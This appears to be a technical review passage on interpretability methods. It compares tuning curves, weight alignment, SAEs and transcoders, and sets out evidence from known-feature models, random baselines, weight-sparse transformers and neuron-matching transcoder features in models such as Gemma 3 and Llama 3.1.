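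A tuning curve plots a unit's average activation against the strength of a feature, so it can show the shape of the response, such as a threshold or saturation. It can also show responses that a correlation would miss. If a neuron is active at medium strengths of a feature but silent at low and high ones, the correlation may be close to zero even though the curve has an obvious peak.

The curve also depends on whether we measure before or after the nonlinearity. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) describes a neuron in a small model that was trained on simple stories and has most of its weights set to zero. The neuron's value before the GELU averages −2.0. It rises above 3.5 on speech verbs such as "whispered" and "announced" and falls below −6.4 mainly on "is" and "are", so before the GELU the neuron is strongly tuned to both groups. But the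 GELU turns −2.0 into about −0.05 and −7 into practically zero. The neuron's output on "is" therefore hardly differs from its output on an average token, and only its response to speech verbs has much effect on later layers.

These measures treat the unit as a given and relate its activity to features. We may also want to know what in the residual stream activates a feature learned from an MLP's output. Such a feature has no reading vector in the stream, because the MLP's neurons lie in between, but we can calculate an approximate one. If the feature's encoder direction is $e$, then apart from a constant its input is

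$$e\cdot\text{MLP}(x)=\sum_n (e\cdot w_{\text{out}}^{(n)})\;\sigma\big(w_{\text{in}}^{(n)}\cdot x+b_n\big)$$

where $n$ runs over the neurons. Its gradient with respect to $x$ is

$$\sum_n (e\cdot w_{\text{out}}^{(n)})\;\sigma'\big(w_{\text{in}}^{(n)}\cdot x+b_n\big)\;w_{\text{in}}^{(n)}$$

For ReLU neurons, $\sigma'$ is 1 when the neuron is active and 0 otherwise, so the gradient is a weighted sum of the input weights of the active neurons. We can compare this gradient with earlier features' decoder directions, just as we would an encoder direction. This method is called local linearisation because it replaces the MLP with the linear function that matches the MLP near one input.

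A feature's gradient at one input supports claims about small changes near that input. Suppose that two ReLU neurons without biases have input weights $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and both activate the feature equally. At the input $(3,-1)$ only the first neuron is active, and the gradient is $(1,0)$. At $(-1,3)$ only the second is active, and the gradient is $(0,1)$. Their average points along $(1,1)$, which has a cosine of only 0.71 with each gradient and describes neither case well. One should check that the individual gradients point in similar directions before using their average. Replacing one word with another can also move the residual stream far enough to switch many neurons on or off, in which case the gradient may predict the change in the feature badly.

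Dunefsky and colleagues developed transcoders partly to avoid this dependence on the input. In their example, a feature for Polish surnames activates a later feature on one text. Analyzing that text doesn't show whether English surnames would do the same, or whether the Polish feature could be active elsewhere without activating the later one. When a transcoder replaces the MLP, a fixed virtual weight describes each direct connection, but the transcoder imitates the MLP with some error.

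Ablation gives the most direct evidence that a feature contributes to a unit's activity on the inputs tested, because it removes the feature from the stream and measures how the unit changes. If we remove the feature just before the unit reads the stream and hold the normalisation fixed, the unit's input falls by exactly $z_j(w\cdot d_j)$. If we remove it earlier, the measured change also includes indirect effects through other units.

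But a small effect doesn't prove that the feature is unimportant. When A and B are both present, the neuron still fires after we remove either one. In the legal example, a typical legal token has ten of the twenty features active and gives the neuron an input of 4.0. Removing one feature lowers this only to 3.6. Ablating features one at a time would suggest that none of them matters, though together they account for the whole response. We can address this by also removing groups of features, but there are too many possible groups to test them all, so we need other evidence to choose among them.

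### The case for weights

Measures based on activations cover only the inputs someone has run. If a feature occurs once in ten million tokens, there is a 90% chance that a sample of a million tokens doesn't contain it. In that case, no correlation, AUC or ablation on the sample can connect the feature to a neuron or head. The dot product $w\cdot d_j$ can be computed whether or not the feature appears, so it can reveal a connection that only rare inputs would activate.

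This advantage is smaller than it seems for learned features, because an SAE or transcoder can only learn features that appear in its training data. Comparing encoder directions with the model's own token vectors, as Liu and Deng did, avoids that limitation. When Dunefsky and colleagues made this comparison for one transcoder feature in the first layer of GPT-2 Small, the highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", all endings of European surnames, most of them Polish.

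They also argue that researchers who have already seen the texts that activate a feature tend to look for connections that fit those texts and overlook the rest. To avoid this bias, they tried to work out what features meant from weights and numerical activations alone, without seeing any tokens. For one feature, the connections led back to features for semicolons, surnames, years and an opening bracket, so they guessed that it responded to semicolons in citations with several references. The texts that activated it most confirmed the guess.

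That study relied on activations to choose which connections to follow, so it doesn't show that weights alone are sufficient. Dunefsky and colleagues ran a better test of the weights by studying how GPT-2 Small handles dates in sentences such as "The war lasted from 1737 to 17". They took the features in a late MLP that varied most across these sentences and followed their strongest weights back through one attention head to features in the first layer. Those first-layer features had two-digit numbers among their highest-scoring tokens. Only 100 of the more than 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary are two-digit numbers, so this is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

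A weight to a feature that never appears in the sample is harder to interpret. It could belong to a mechanism the model rarely uses or be interference, like the weight from "IN" to "utions", and it looks the same in both cases. Interference weights are still real connections, and Olah and colleagues mention a hypothesis that these weights help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a network fail. They think AI alignment research can probably ignore most interference weights, but they aren't fully convinced.

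A researcher can test whether a unit responds to a feature by writing text that contains the feature or by adding its decoder direction to the residual stream. A response confirms the connection. To find out whether the connection is useful to the model, the researcher would also have to remove the weight and measure the change in loss on text that contains the feature.

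## Tests on models whose features are known

Adding a decoder direction to the residual stream tests a unit against the dictionary's version of a feature, which may differ from the one the model uses. A low cosine could therefore mean either that the unit has little to do with the feature or that the SAE or transcoder learned the feature's direction badly.

As with encoders and decoders, one cosine only limits the other. If a unit has a cosine of $s$ with a learned direction, and that direction has a cosine of $r$ with the true feature, the unit's cosine with the true feature lies in the range

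$$rs\pm\sqrt{(1-r^2)(1-s^2)}$$

If $r$ and $s$ are both 0.7, the range is −0.02 to 1, so a measured score of 0.7 is compatible with anything from no relationship to a perfect match. If $r$ is 0.95 and $s$ stays at 0.7, the range narrows to 0.44 to 0.89. Nobody knows $r$ for an ordinary language model because its true features are unknown. Researchers therefore build models or datasets whose features they can list, and measure the dictionary's error separately from the unit's.

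### A language model with known neurons

Korznikov and colleagues built the Sparse Transformer, the story model from which they distilled polysemantic neurons, for this purpose. Each MLP has 8,192 ungated neurons, reads a residual stream of 256 dimensions and keeps only the eight largest activations:

$$\text{MLP}(x)=V_{\text{out}}\,\text{TopK}\big(\text{ReLU}(V_{\text{in}}x)\big)=\sum_{i\in S(x)}a_i(x)\,v_i$$

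Here $S(x)$ is the set of neurons left active, $a_i$ is a neuron's activation, and $v_i$ is its output weight vector. The output is exactly a sum of at most eight known vectors, which is the kind of sum that SAEs and transcoders are trained to find.

The neurons also seem interpretable. A language model described 100 of them from their strongest activations, then used the descriptions to predict where they were active. It was right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for neurons in an ordinary model with the same loss and 67% for neurons in an ordinary model of the same width (guessing gives 50%). For 15 of 16 prompts, keeping 50 or fewer neurons and setting the rest to zero preserved at least 95% of the expected next word's usual probability. The median number needed was 12.

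Korznikov and colleagues then trained an SAE and a transcoder on layer 2. The SAE had to reconstruct the MLP's output from that same output, while the transcoder had to produce it from the MLP's input. Both had 8,192 features with eight active at a time, matching the true numbers, which researchers can't do with ordinary models. The scores below are mean-max cosine similarities, averaged over the true vectors. The other settings used four or 16 active features, or two other ways of enforcing sparsity.

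| Learned direction | True vector | Score with 8 active | Range in other settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcoder decoder | Output weights | 0.709 | 0.559–0.720 |
| SAE decoder | Output weights | 0.465 | 0.365–0.469 |
| Transcoder encoder | Input weights | 0.564 | 0.422–0.593 |
| SAE encoder | Output weights | 0.410 | 0.314–0.415 |

The transcoder's decoder directions scored 52.6% higher than the SAE's, and its reconstruction error was 3.8 times lower. Among 8,192 random directions spread evenly over the 256 dimensions, the best match to a given neuron would have a cosine of about 0.24. Both dictionaries scored above that, though real activations are anisotropic, which would raise the chance level somewhat.

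In this model the neurons are the true features, so a perfect dictionary would match every neuron exactly. On the input side, the average best match with the transcoder is 0.564, which is below the lower of the two thresholds that Shabalin and Piotrowski used. Some of the neurons that fail such a threshold in an ordinary model may therefore fail because the dictionary is imperfect.

An average also doesn't show how many neurons the dictionary recovered. An average of 0.709 could mean that every neuron has a mediocre match, or that 62% have perfect matches and the rest are at the chance level of 0.24. Similarly, the SAE's 0.465 could mean that 30% have perfect matches and the rest are at chance.

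The input weights are probably harder to recover because errors in them affect the reconstruction less. If a decoder direction is wrong, the reconstruction is wrong whenever the feature is active. An error in an encoder direction matters only if it changes the feature's activation on real inputs, so the encoder can be quite wrong along directions in which the inputs hardly vary. The SAE's encoder, however, reads the MLP's output, so it has no counterpart among the neurons' input weights. Korznikov and colleagues compared it with the output weights instead, which isn't a fair test because an encoder should point partly away from overlapping features.

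### Why the transcoder did better

The SAE's task seems easier than the transcoder's, because the SAE receives the vector it has to reconstruct and could learn the true output weights as its decoder. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that an SAE can learn directions that reconstruct the output without matching the neurons, whereas a transcoder also has to reproduce how the output depends on the input.

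A more specific difficulty for the SAE is that its encoder must identify which eight of the 8,192 neurons were active from their summed output. Suppose the output weights were random unit vectors, eight neurons were active at strength 1, and the encoder used the true output directions. The active neurons would give readings near 1, while the inactive ones would give false readings with a standard deviation of 0.18 and a maximum of about 0.67. If one of the eight were active at only half strength, an inactive neuron would usually take its place among the eight highest readings. A trained encoder can reduce this interference but not remove it. The transcoder avoids the problem because it receives the MLP's input, and applying the neurons' own input weights to that input identifies exactly the right eight.

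But this advantage depends on the model's design. Like the Sparse Transformer's MLP, a transcoder computes one dot product per feature, keeps a few of the results and writes one vector for each. When Korznikov and colleagues changed the number of active features and the sparsity rule so that the transcoder no longer matched the MLP exactly, it still scored at least 1.5 times as high as the SAE. These changes affect only the selection step, however. An ordinary MLP has many neurons active at once, and in recent models each neuron multiplies two dot products. Transcoders may well still outscore SAEs there, but there is no reason to expect the same 52.6%.

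Korznikov and colleagues acknowledge that the model is small and its text simple, so its neurons mostly concern surface patterns, characters' states and storytelling conventions. Even in this model, a neuron's input weights don't fully determine what it responds to. A neuron is active only if its value is among the eight largest, so the same dot product can activate it on one token and not on another.

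### Tuning and weights in the compressed layer

Korznikov and colleagues compared tuning directly with weights in the smaller, dense copy of layer 2. For each neuron in the copy, they measured how active each original neuron tended to be when the copy's neuron was active. They then averaged the original neurons' weight vectors, weighted by these activity levels, and compared the result with the weights the copy's neuron had learned. The cosine similarities clustered around 0.60 for both input and output weights, compared with about 0.15 after shuffling.

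A neuron's tuning is therefore clearly reflected in its weights, but a cosine of 0.60 accounts for only 36% of their squared length. Part of the remainder could be inhibition, since the average uses only positive amounts and can't include features that keep a neuron silent. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the neuron's weights are a linear combination of the features it encodes. That alone would be trivial, because 8,192 vectors in 256 dimensions can normally be combined to give any vector. The result is informative because amounts taken from the activations predict the weights far better than shuffled amounts do.

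Searching for the single best-aligned feature would work much worse. About 150 features supply 80% of a typical neuron's activity here. If a neuron mixed that many perpendicular features equally, its cosine with each would be 0.08, a third of the highest cosine expected by chance.

### Good reconstructions from the wrong features

In the Sparse Transformer, the dictionary with the better reconstruction also had the better directions. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used synthetic data in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* to show that reconstruction is not, in general, a reliable guide to the quality of the directions. They drew 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions and made each activation vector by adding about 20 of them with varying strengths. They then trained four kinds of SAE with 3,200 features and a target of 20 active at once, again matching the true values.

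When all features were equally common, three of the four SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the true features. For one of these SAEs, only three of the 3,200 true features had a cosine above 0.8 with any decoder direction. The fourth, a TopK SAE, keeps a fixed number of features for every input and recovered 99.9% of the true features.

A dictionary unrelated to the true features can explain most of the variance. In 100 dimensions, the best of 3,200 random directions has a cosine of about 0.35 with any given vector, so it accounts for 12% of the vector's squared length. Twenty steps, each removing 12% of what is left, would account for 92%. This is only a rough estimate for an SAE, because later steps remove somewhat less than 12% and an SAE doesn't search step by step.

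Features in real networks differ greatly in how often they occur. When the synthetic features did too, all four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, although the TopK SAE recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7–9%. The SAEs could explain this much variance with few features partly because they recovered mostly the common ones. The most common 9% of features produce about 59% of all activations, and the most common 43% produce nearly 99%. Even so, explained variance was about the same whether an SAE had found 43% of the features or 7%.

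The features in this test occurred independently, unlike those of a language model. On a separate synthetic benchmark with correlated features, the TopK SAE again had the highest recovery scores, at 0.64 and 0.83 depending on how many features could be active. The other three scored below 0.5, although they explained 77–89% of the variance. But the TopK design isn't a general solution, since the SAE that scored 0.465 on the Sparse Transformer also used it.

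The result means that a unit tuned to a rare feature may have no counterpart in the dictionary, even if the dictionary reconstructs activations well. The unit's highest alignment score would then be low, or would be with a common feature that overlaps with the rare one.

### Dictionaries with random parts

On real language models, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted versions. The first had frozen random decoder directions, so it could learn only when to use each direction. The second had frozen random encoder directions and could learn only its thresholds and decoder. The third could adjust its decoder directions, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. The table shows results for one type of SAE on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Probing measures how well a single SAE feature identifies a concept such as sentiment.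 Editing measures whether changing features can alter one fact, such as which country a city is in, without altering others.

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Across two models and several layers, fully trained SAEs explained significantly more variance than the baselines in all 30 comparisons, and they were significantly better in 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Korznikov and colleagues' claim that the baselines match fully trained SAEs is too strong. Their comparison takes the best baseline for each measure, and no single baseline does well on all of them. The results do show that directions that were not learned can get respectable scores. Even with random encoders,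 about 30% of features had descriptions that predicted their activity with more than 70% accuracy.

The decoder directions in the strongest baseline are also only partly random, because they can move as long as each keeps a cosine of at least 0.8 with a random vector. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that an arbitrary feature has practically no chance of lying within the range this allows, which rules out a close match but not a partial one. A direction can meet the requirement and still have a cosine of 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to its random vector, which is far above chance. When the researchers raised the required cosine to 0.95, which lowers this limit to 0.31, the probing score fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68. Directions may therefore be useful even if they align only modestly with the features the model represents.

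The same geometry limits how closely a neuron can align with a decoder direction. In one ordinary SAE with an unrestricted decoder, the cosines between decoder directions and their random starting points were still concentrated near 0.8 after 10% of training. By then, explained variance, the usual measure of progress, had reached 82%, close to its final 86%. If a direction kept a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point, a neuron that perfectly matched the learned part would have a cosine of only 0.6 with the whole direction, unless the starting point happened to align with the neuron too.

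A poor dictionary is much more likely to hide a match than to create a very close one. In thousands of dimensions, a random direction has essentially no chance of reaching a cosine of 0.9 with a neuron's weights, so a score that high shows that the dictionary reflects something in the model, though not necessarily a single feature. Low and middling scores need a control, such as a dictionary trained with a random decoder drawn from the covariance of the activations, as in one of the baselines. If that dictionary matches the same units equally often, the matches don't depend on what the ordinary dictionary learned. The same protocol would work for transcoders, which this study didn't test.

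### Dictionaries trained on random models

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained the SAE as usual but randomised the transformer. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one version, they replaced every weight matrix with random numbers with the same mean and variance. In another, they kept the trained token vectors and randomised the other weights, and in a third they used the weights from before training. As a control, they gave the trained model a new random vector each time a token appeared, so that no token had a consistent representation.

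A language model predicted SAE feature activity from descriptions about as well for the randomised transformers as for the trained ones, especially in the larger models. Its predictions for the control were close to chance. Much of the features' apparent meaning therefore came from the text itself. If a token vector is $x=Dz$, where $z$ is sparse, multiplying it by any weight matrix $W$ gives $Wx=(WD)z$, which has the same sparse code but different directions. Heap and colleagues found in small experiments that random MLPs can also make their outputs look sparser than their inputs, but they leave open which effect matters more in transformers.

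The models did differ on one measure, the variety of tokens that activated each feature. This variety grew in the later layers of trained transformers, whereas the features of randomised transformers mostly stayed tied to one or a few tokens. Heap and colleagues therefore claim only that average description scores can't establish that SAEs learn something from training, not that SAEs learn nothing from it.

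They didn't measure alignment with weights, but their random models would matter most as a control for alignment with output weights. A neuron with random weights still adds its output vector to the residual stream whenever it is active, so an SAE could learn that vector as a feature. Random input weights are independent of what earlier layers write, so they have no such direct route to high alignment.

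### Models with few weights

Another approach avoids the dictionary by training a model whose own parts are easier to interpret. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained transformers at OpenAI on Python code, setting all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 stayed nonzero. Each neuron could therefore read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, which they call channels.

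The zero weights give the coordinates a meaning they lack in an ordinary transformer, because rotating the residual stream would destroy the zeros. Alignment with a channel also becomes easy to interpret, because a neuron that reads only four channels has only four inputs to consider.

One circuit selects a single or double quotation mark to close a string. In the first MLP, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another distinguishes the two types. An attention head ten layers later uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string. These components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task uses nine. Across 20 simple tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary model with the same pretraining loss.

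Gao and colleagues also used the weights to predict behaviour that they hadn't used to find the circuit. To decide whether a list is nested, one model averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. The signal should therefore fade in long lists, and a stray bracket in an earlier comment should add to it. Longer lists and stray brackets both made the model close lists wrongly, as predicted.

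Even so, a unit with few connections can have more than one meaning. Some neurons in the string circuit had other uses elsewhere in the training text, and Gao and colleagues thought the bracket circuit would be hard to trace without examples of the task. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* tests single weights over the whole range of text. The method removes a weight, has a language model propose a rule for where its removal matters, and checks the rule on new text. A weight passes if restoring it only where the rule applies undoes at least 75% of the damage and restoring it everywhere else undoes at most 25%. In the model from Gao and colleagues, 15% of nonzero weights passed reliably. The rate was 9.6% in a sparse model trained on stories and 1.5% in an ordinary model with the same architecture. So sparsity helps a great deal, but most nonzero weights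 in the sparse models have no short description that works.

None of this carries over directly to ordinary models, whose neurons read from nearly every coordinate. Training a weight-sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as training an ordinary one of similar ability, so replacing large models with sparse ones is impractical. Gao and colleagues tried to connect the two by training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with a learned translation between their activations at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's quotation-mark channel and translated the change into the ordinary model's activations, the ordinary model became much more likely to close with a single quotation mark. The effect was weaker on a second task. But each translation is itself a kind of SAE, with the sparse model's channels as its features, so it can get directions wrong in the same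 ways.

Making a model sparse after training may not help either. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) removed up to 90% of the weights from trained vision transformers. The circuits then had fewer weights but involved slightly more heads and neurons. Further training can produce simpler circuits, though not necessarily the original ones. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trained GPT-2 further to make its attention sparse. The new attention patterns matched the old ones better than chance, but only to a limited extent. A unit's alignment in the sparse version is therefore weak evidence about the same unit in the original.

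## Transcoder features that match single neurons

The Sparse Transformer's transcoder had an easy target, because each of the model's neurons was already a feature. Researchers expected few learned features to match a single neuron in ordinary language models, and early measurements supported this. In his 2023 replication, Neel Nanda found that about 4% of SAE features aligned with a single MLP neuron, while about 92% were spread over many neurons.

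That result was consistent with the view that learned dictionaries should replace neurons as the units for explaining a model. But every feature counted equally, whether it was active on every page or once in a million tokens.

### Neurons as a rival to learned features

A circuit is the set of units that a model needs for a particular task. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested whether circuits need more neurons than SAE features. Their main task was to choose the right verb form, such as "are" after "The parents", including in sentences where another noun comes between subject and verb. They ranked the units of Llama 3.1 8B by their estimated effect on this choice, kept the top ones and set all the others to their average activations. If $m$ is the gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong verb forms, the circuit's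 faithfulness is

$$\frac{m(\text{circuit})-m(\varnothing)}{m(\text{full model})-m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m(\varnothing)$ is the gap when every unit is set to its average. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit does the whole job. As a second check, they set the circuit to its average and kept everything else, which should bring the same ratio down to 0. About 200 neurons came close to both ideals, which made neuron circuits about as small as SAE circuits.

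Earlier studies had found neurons much worse, partly because they treated the coordinates of the MLP's output as neurons. Those coordinates belong to the residual stream and have no special status. Switching to the neurons' own activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller. The rest of the improvement came from RelP, a better way of estimating each unit's effect. RelP freezes the attention weights, the normalisation and part of each neuron's nonlinearity at their values for the given text, then uses the gradient of the resulting nearly linear model.

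Neurons in a small circuit can have more than one meaning. A neuron that detected both plural subjects and HTTP requests would work just as well in this circuit, because the test sentences contain no HTTP requests. Arora and colleagues examined meaning more directly in a second experiment, using a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 neurons with large effects and picked out 23 whose automatic descriptions made sense. These formed six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". For five of the six groups, rescaling the group's activations changed the model's answer. On most of 50 similar questions, rescaling a single neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital. So some interpretable neurons have strong effects, but we can't tell whether they are typical from 23 hand-picked out of 257.

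Ye and colleagues had already run neurons through a standard set of tests for SAE features, on five models. In the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, a language model's descriptions predicted activity with a score of 0.79 for transcoder features, 0.78 for SAE features and 0.71 for neurons. Keeping only the ten most active neurons on each token raised the neurons' score to 0.77. (A randomly initialised model scored 0.68, so the differences are small but so is the usable part of the scale.)

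One of the researchers also read the strongest examples for 50 units of each kind, without knowing which kind of unit they came from. The researcher could interpret 27 of the transcoder features, 15 of the SAE features and 14 of the neurons. Most of the transcoder's advantage came from surface patterns, such as a particular word. For broader concepts, the counts were 11, 9 and 8.

If neurons and learned features do about equally well, they might be the same things. Ye and colleagues checked this by comparing neurons' output weights with transcoder decoder directions. Only 3.2% of the transcoder's 16,384 features had a cosine above 0.9 with any neuron, and 66% had no cosine above 0.3. But the comparison was likely to miss matches. It used the largest signed cosine, so it would have missed a feature that copied a neuron's negative activations, because that feature's decoder points along $-w_{\text{out}}$.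 The transcoder was also too narrow to copy the positive and negative activations of all 9,216 neurons in the layer, which would take 18,432 features. Like Nanda's count, the percentages don't account for how often each feature is active.

### Matching on both sides

Shabalin and Piotrowski argued that many transcoder features closely match single neurons. When they explained the same prediction once with transcoder features and once with neurons, the two explanations often contained nearly identical units. The matching features and neurons activated most strongly on similar examples, promoted similar words and had similar connections.

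The formal definition of a neuron feature uses only weights. A transcoder feature is a neuron feature if the cosine similarity between its encoder and a neuron's effective encoder exceeds a threshold, and the cosine similarity between its decoder and that neuron's output weights exceeds the same threshold. Both matches must be with the same neuron and the same sign of its activation. Otherwise, a feature's encoder could match one neuron while its decoder matched another.

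If we plot each feature's encoder cosine against its decoder cosine, most transcoders show a broad cloud of features with low or middling values and a tight cluster with high values on both axes. The best threshold for separating the two groups varies from 0.6 to 0.9 depending on the transcoder, so the percentage of features that match single neurons is hard to interpret without the threshold used.

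Shabalin and Piotrowski applied the definition to 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. Neuron features made up a small part of most dictionaries, but on average they were active more than ten times as often as other features. The table shows results for four Gemma 3 models whose transcoders all have 262,144 features per layer. The second column is the share of the dictionary it would take to give every neuron one feature for each sign.

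| Model | Needed for two per neuron | Share of dictionary, later half of layers | Share of activations, later half of layers | Share of dictionary, one layer | Share of activations, one layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 5.3% | 3.6% | 48% | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| 4B | 7.8% | 7.2% | 53% | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| 12B | 11.7% | 10.7% | 43% | 15.6% | 73.7% |
| 27B | 16.4% | 17.7% | 55% | 37.1% | 82.8% |

The averages over the later half use a threshold of 0.7. The single-layer figures use a threshold of 0.6 and come from the layer two-thirds of the way through each model.

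The share of dictionary features that match single neurons grows with model size, mainly because larger models have more neurons while the dictionaries stay the same size. The averages over later layers are close to the second column, as they would be if nearly every neuron had two features, one for each sign. The single layer in the 27B model has more than twice as many neuron features as neuron-sign pairs, so many of these features must share a neuron and sign.

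The share of activations rises steadily with model size only at the single layer. Averaged over the later half of the layers, it goes up and down as models get larger, so there is little basis for saying that larger models rely more on neuron features. This average ranged from 14% to 59% across all 13 transcoders and was above 50% in seven.

In a 1B model, 3.6% of the features supply nearly half of the activations, so a share as small as Nanda's 4% doesn't show that neuron-like features are unimportant. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because his SAE and model were of a different kind.

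Neuron features are usually more common later in the network. In the Gemma 3 4B transcoder, they account for almost none of the activations in the first layers but more than half from the middle onwards. In two of the 13 transcoders, their share is smaller in the later half of the layers than in the earlier half. Shabalin and Piotrowski also looked at attribution graphs, which show how features influence each other in producing one prediction. For nearly every transcoder, neuron features made up about 40% or more of the features in these graphs in the last third of the layers, but at most a third in the first third. Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that early neurons may be more polysemantic and therefore less useful to copy.

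They also trained transcoders of increasing width on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, keeping 64 features active at a time. The share of neurons whose output weights matched some decoder at 0.7 rose from 78% with 32,000 features to 93% with 256,000, and then stopped rising. They take this to mean that every neuron eventually gets a feature, but this measurement ignored the encoders. When the encoder also had to match, the number of neuron features rose from 8,100 to 14,200, then fell to 11,500 with a million features. The layer has 20,480 combinations of neuron and sign, so at most 69% of them had a neuron feature at any width.

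Neuron features supplied 13% to 25% of activations in these transcoders. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained JumpReLU transcoders, which keep every feature above a learned threshold rather than a fixed number of features, the share at the same layer was about 47%. The share therefore depends on the transcoder's training method as well as on the model.

### Does the feature fire when the neuron does?

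The definition uses only weights, so it doesn't determine whether a feature and its neuron are active on the same tokens. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested this on Gemma 3 4B by using the neuron's activation to predict whether the feature was active, and found a median AUC of 0.977.

This result understates how well neuron features perform, because the sample included many features that don't qualify as neuron features. Pairs in the sample needed a decoder cosine of at least 0.8, but their encoder cosine could range from 0.3 to 1. The results differ greatly when we separate the pairs by encoder cosine (these values are converted from a rescaled AUC).

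| Encoder cosine | Median AUC |
|---|---|
| 0.30–0.50 | 0.61 |
| 0.50–0.70 | 0.66 |
| 0.70–0.85 | 0.98 |
| 0.85–1.00 | 0.998 |

Among features that write almost the same thing as a neuron, those that also read along nearly the same direction are active on nearly the same tokens, while the others often aren't. Weights therefore predict tuning very well for this kind of pair when both the read and write directions match. The AUC only compares the feature with the neuron and doesn't show what either responds to, so a feature that faithfully copies a polysemantic neuron will score well but also be polysemantic.

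Neuron features are also active less often than their neurons, with a median ratio of about one third. This is compatible with a high AUC. For example, if a neuron counts as active when its activation exceeds 2, and its feature is active exactly when that activation exceeds 5, the neuron's activation predicts the feature perfectly even though the feature is inactive between 2 and 5. The ratio also depends on the cut-off for counting a neuron as active. Here, a neuron had to be among the 32 most active on a token.

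Shabalin and Piotrowski describe a neuron feature as firing on a subset of its neuron's contexts. This holds for strong activations but less well for weak ones. The neuron typically ranked 12th on tokens where its feature was the most active feature, and about 250th where its feature was the 32nd most active.

A feature can also have similar tuning to a neuron without having similar weights. Earlier research on Claude 3.5 Haiku had found features that are most active a certain number of characters into a line and help determine when the model starts a new one. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for similar features in Gemma 3 4B. They broke passages of *Pride and Prejudice* into lines of fixed width and plotted each unit's average activity against its position in the line. At layer 20, seven of the eight features with the clearest peaks followed the tuning curve of a single neuron. Most of the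 seven were neuron features, but one had weights that didn't align with its neuron's, although its curve was a similar, sharper one.

The eighth feature shows why similar tuning curves are weak evidence of a shared mechanism. Its curve had no sharp peak and correlated above 0.7 with the curves of 462 neurons, but none of those neurons had weights aligned with the feature. Many directions in the residual stream can carry information about something as smooth as position in a line, so units that read along different directions can have nearly the same curve.

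### What neuron features contribute

A transcoder should reproduce how the MLP's output responds to its input, not just the output itself. For small changes around an input $x$, this response is the MLP's Jacobian, a $d\times d$ matrix that says how much each output coordinate changes when each input coordinate changes. Both the MLP's Jacobian and the transcoder's are sums with one term per unit:

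$$J_{\text{MLP}}=\sum_i w_{\text{out}}^{(i)}\,(\nabla_x a_i)^\top,\qquad J_{\text{TC}}=\sum_{j\ \text{active}} d_j\,e_j^\top$$

Here $i$ runs over neurons and $j$ over the features active at $x$, with decoder directions $d_j$ and encoder directions $e_j$. Jacobian alignment is the cosine between the two matrices when we treat each as one long vector:

$$\frac{\langle J_{\text{MLP}},J_{\text{TC}}\rangle}{\lVert J_{\text{MLP}}\rVert_F\,\lVert J_{\text{TC}}\rVert_F}$$

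The inner product multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. For one feature and one neuron, it reduces to the product of their decoder and encoder cosines, $\cos(d_j,w_{\text{out}})\times\cos(e_j,\nabla_x a)$. The feature's Jacobian alignment with that neuron's term is therefore 0.49 when both cosines are 0.7, and 0.81 when both are 0.9.

At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the whole transcoder had an alignment of about 0.3 with the MLP. The neuron features alone also reached about 0.3, while the other features together reached only about 0.05. Later layers and larger Gemma models gave similar results, except in the last few layers, where the other features did better. Keeping as many of the MLP's own neurons as the transcoder had active features gave an alignment 0.1 to 0.2 higher.

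Some of the difference follows from the definition of neuron features, which makes them similar to terms in the MLP's sum. But a feature that combined several active neurons would also resemble their terms, so it should score well too. The low score for the other features suggests that few of them combine neurons this way, or that they do so only loosely. The measure covers only very small changes, so a feature could still predict what happens when one word replaces another. Shabalin and Piotrowski didn't test that with the Jacobian.

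Shabalin and Piotrowski tested larger effects on arithmetic. Earlier research had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in layer 18, which write to a 16-dimensional subspace of the residual stream. Setting those neurons to zero lowers accuracy from 94.3% to 23.6%. From a public transcoder for this layer, Shabalin and Piotrowski selected the 87 features whose decoders had a projection of at least 0.4 on the subspace. A random direction would have a projection of about 0.06. Of the 87 features, 63 had a decoder cosine similarity above 0.7 with one of the 28 neurons. The other 24 were less closely aligned, especially in their encoders.

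Subtracting the contributions of all 87 features from the MLP's output lowered accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%, nearly as far as removing the neurons did. According to the appendix, removing only the 63 close matches lowered accuracy to 75.2%, and removing only the other 24 features had no noticeable effect. The paper's main text nevertheless attributes the drop from removing all 87 to neuron features.

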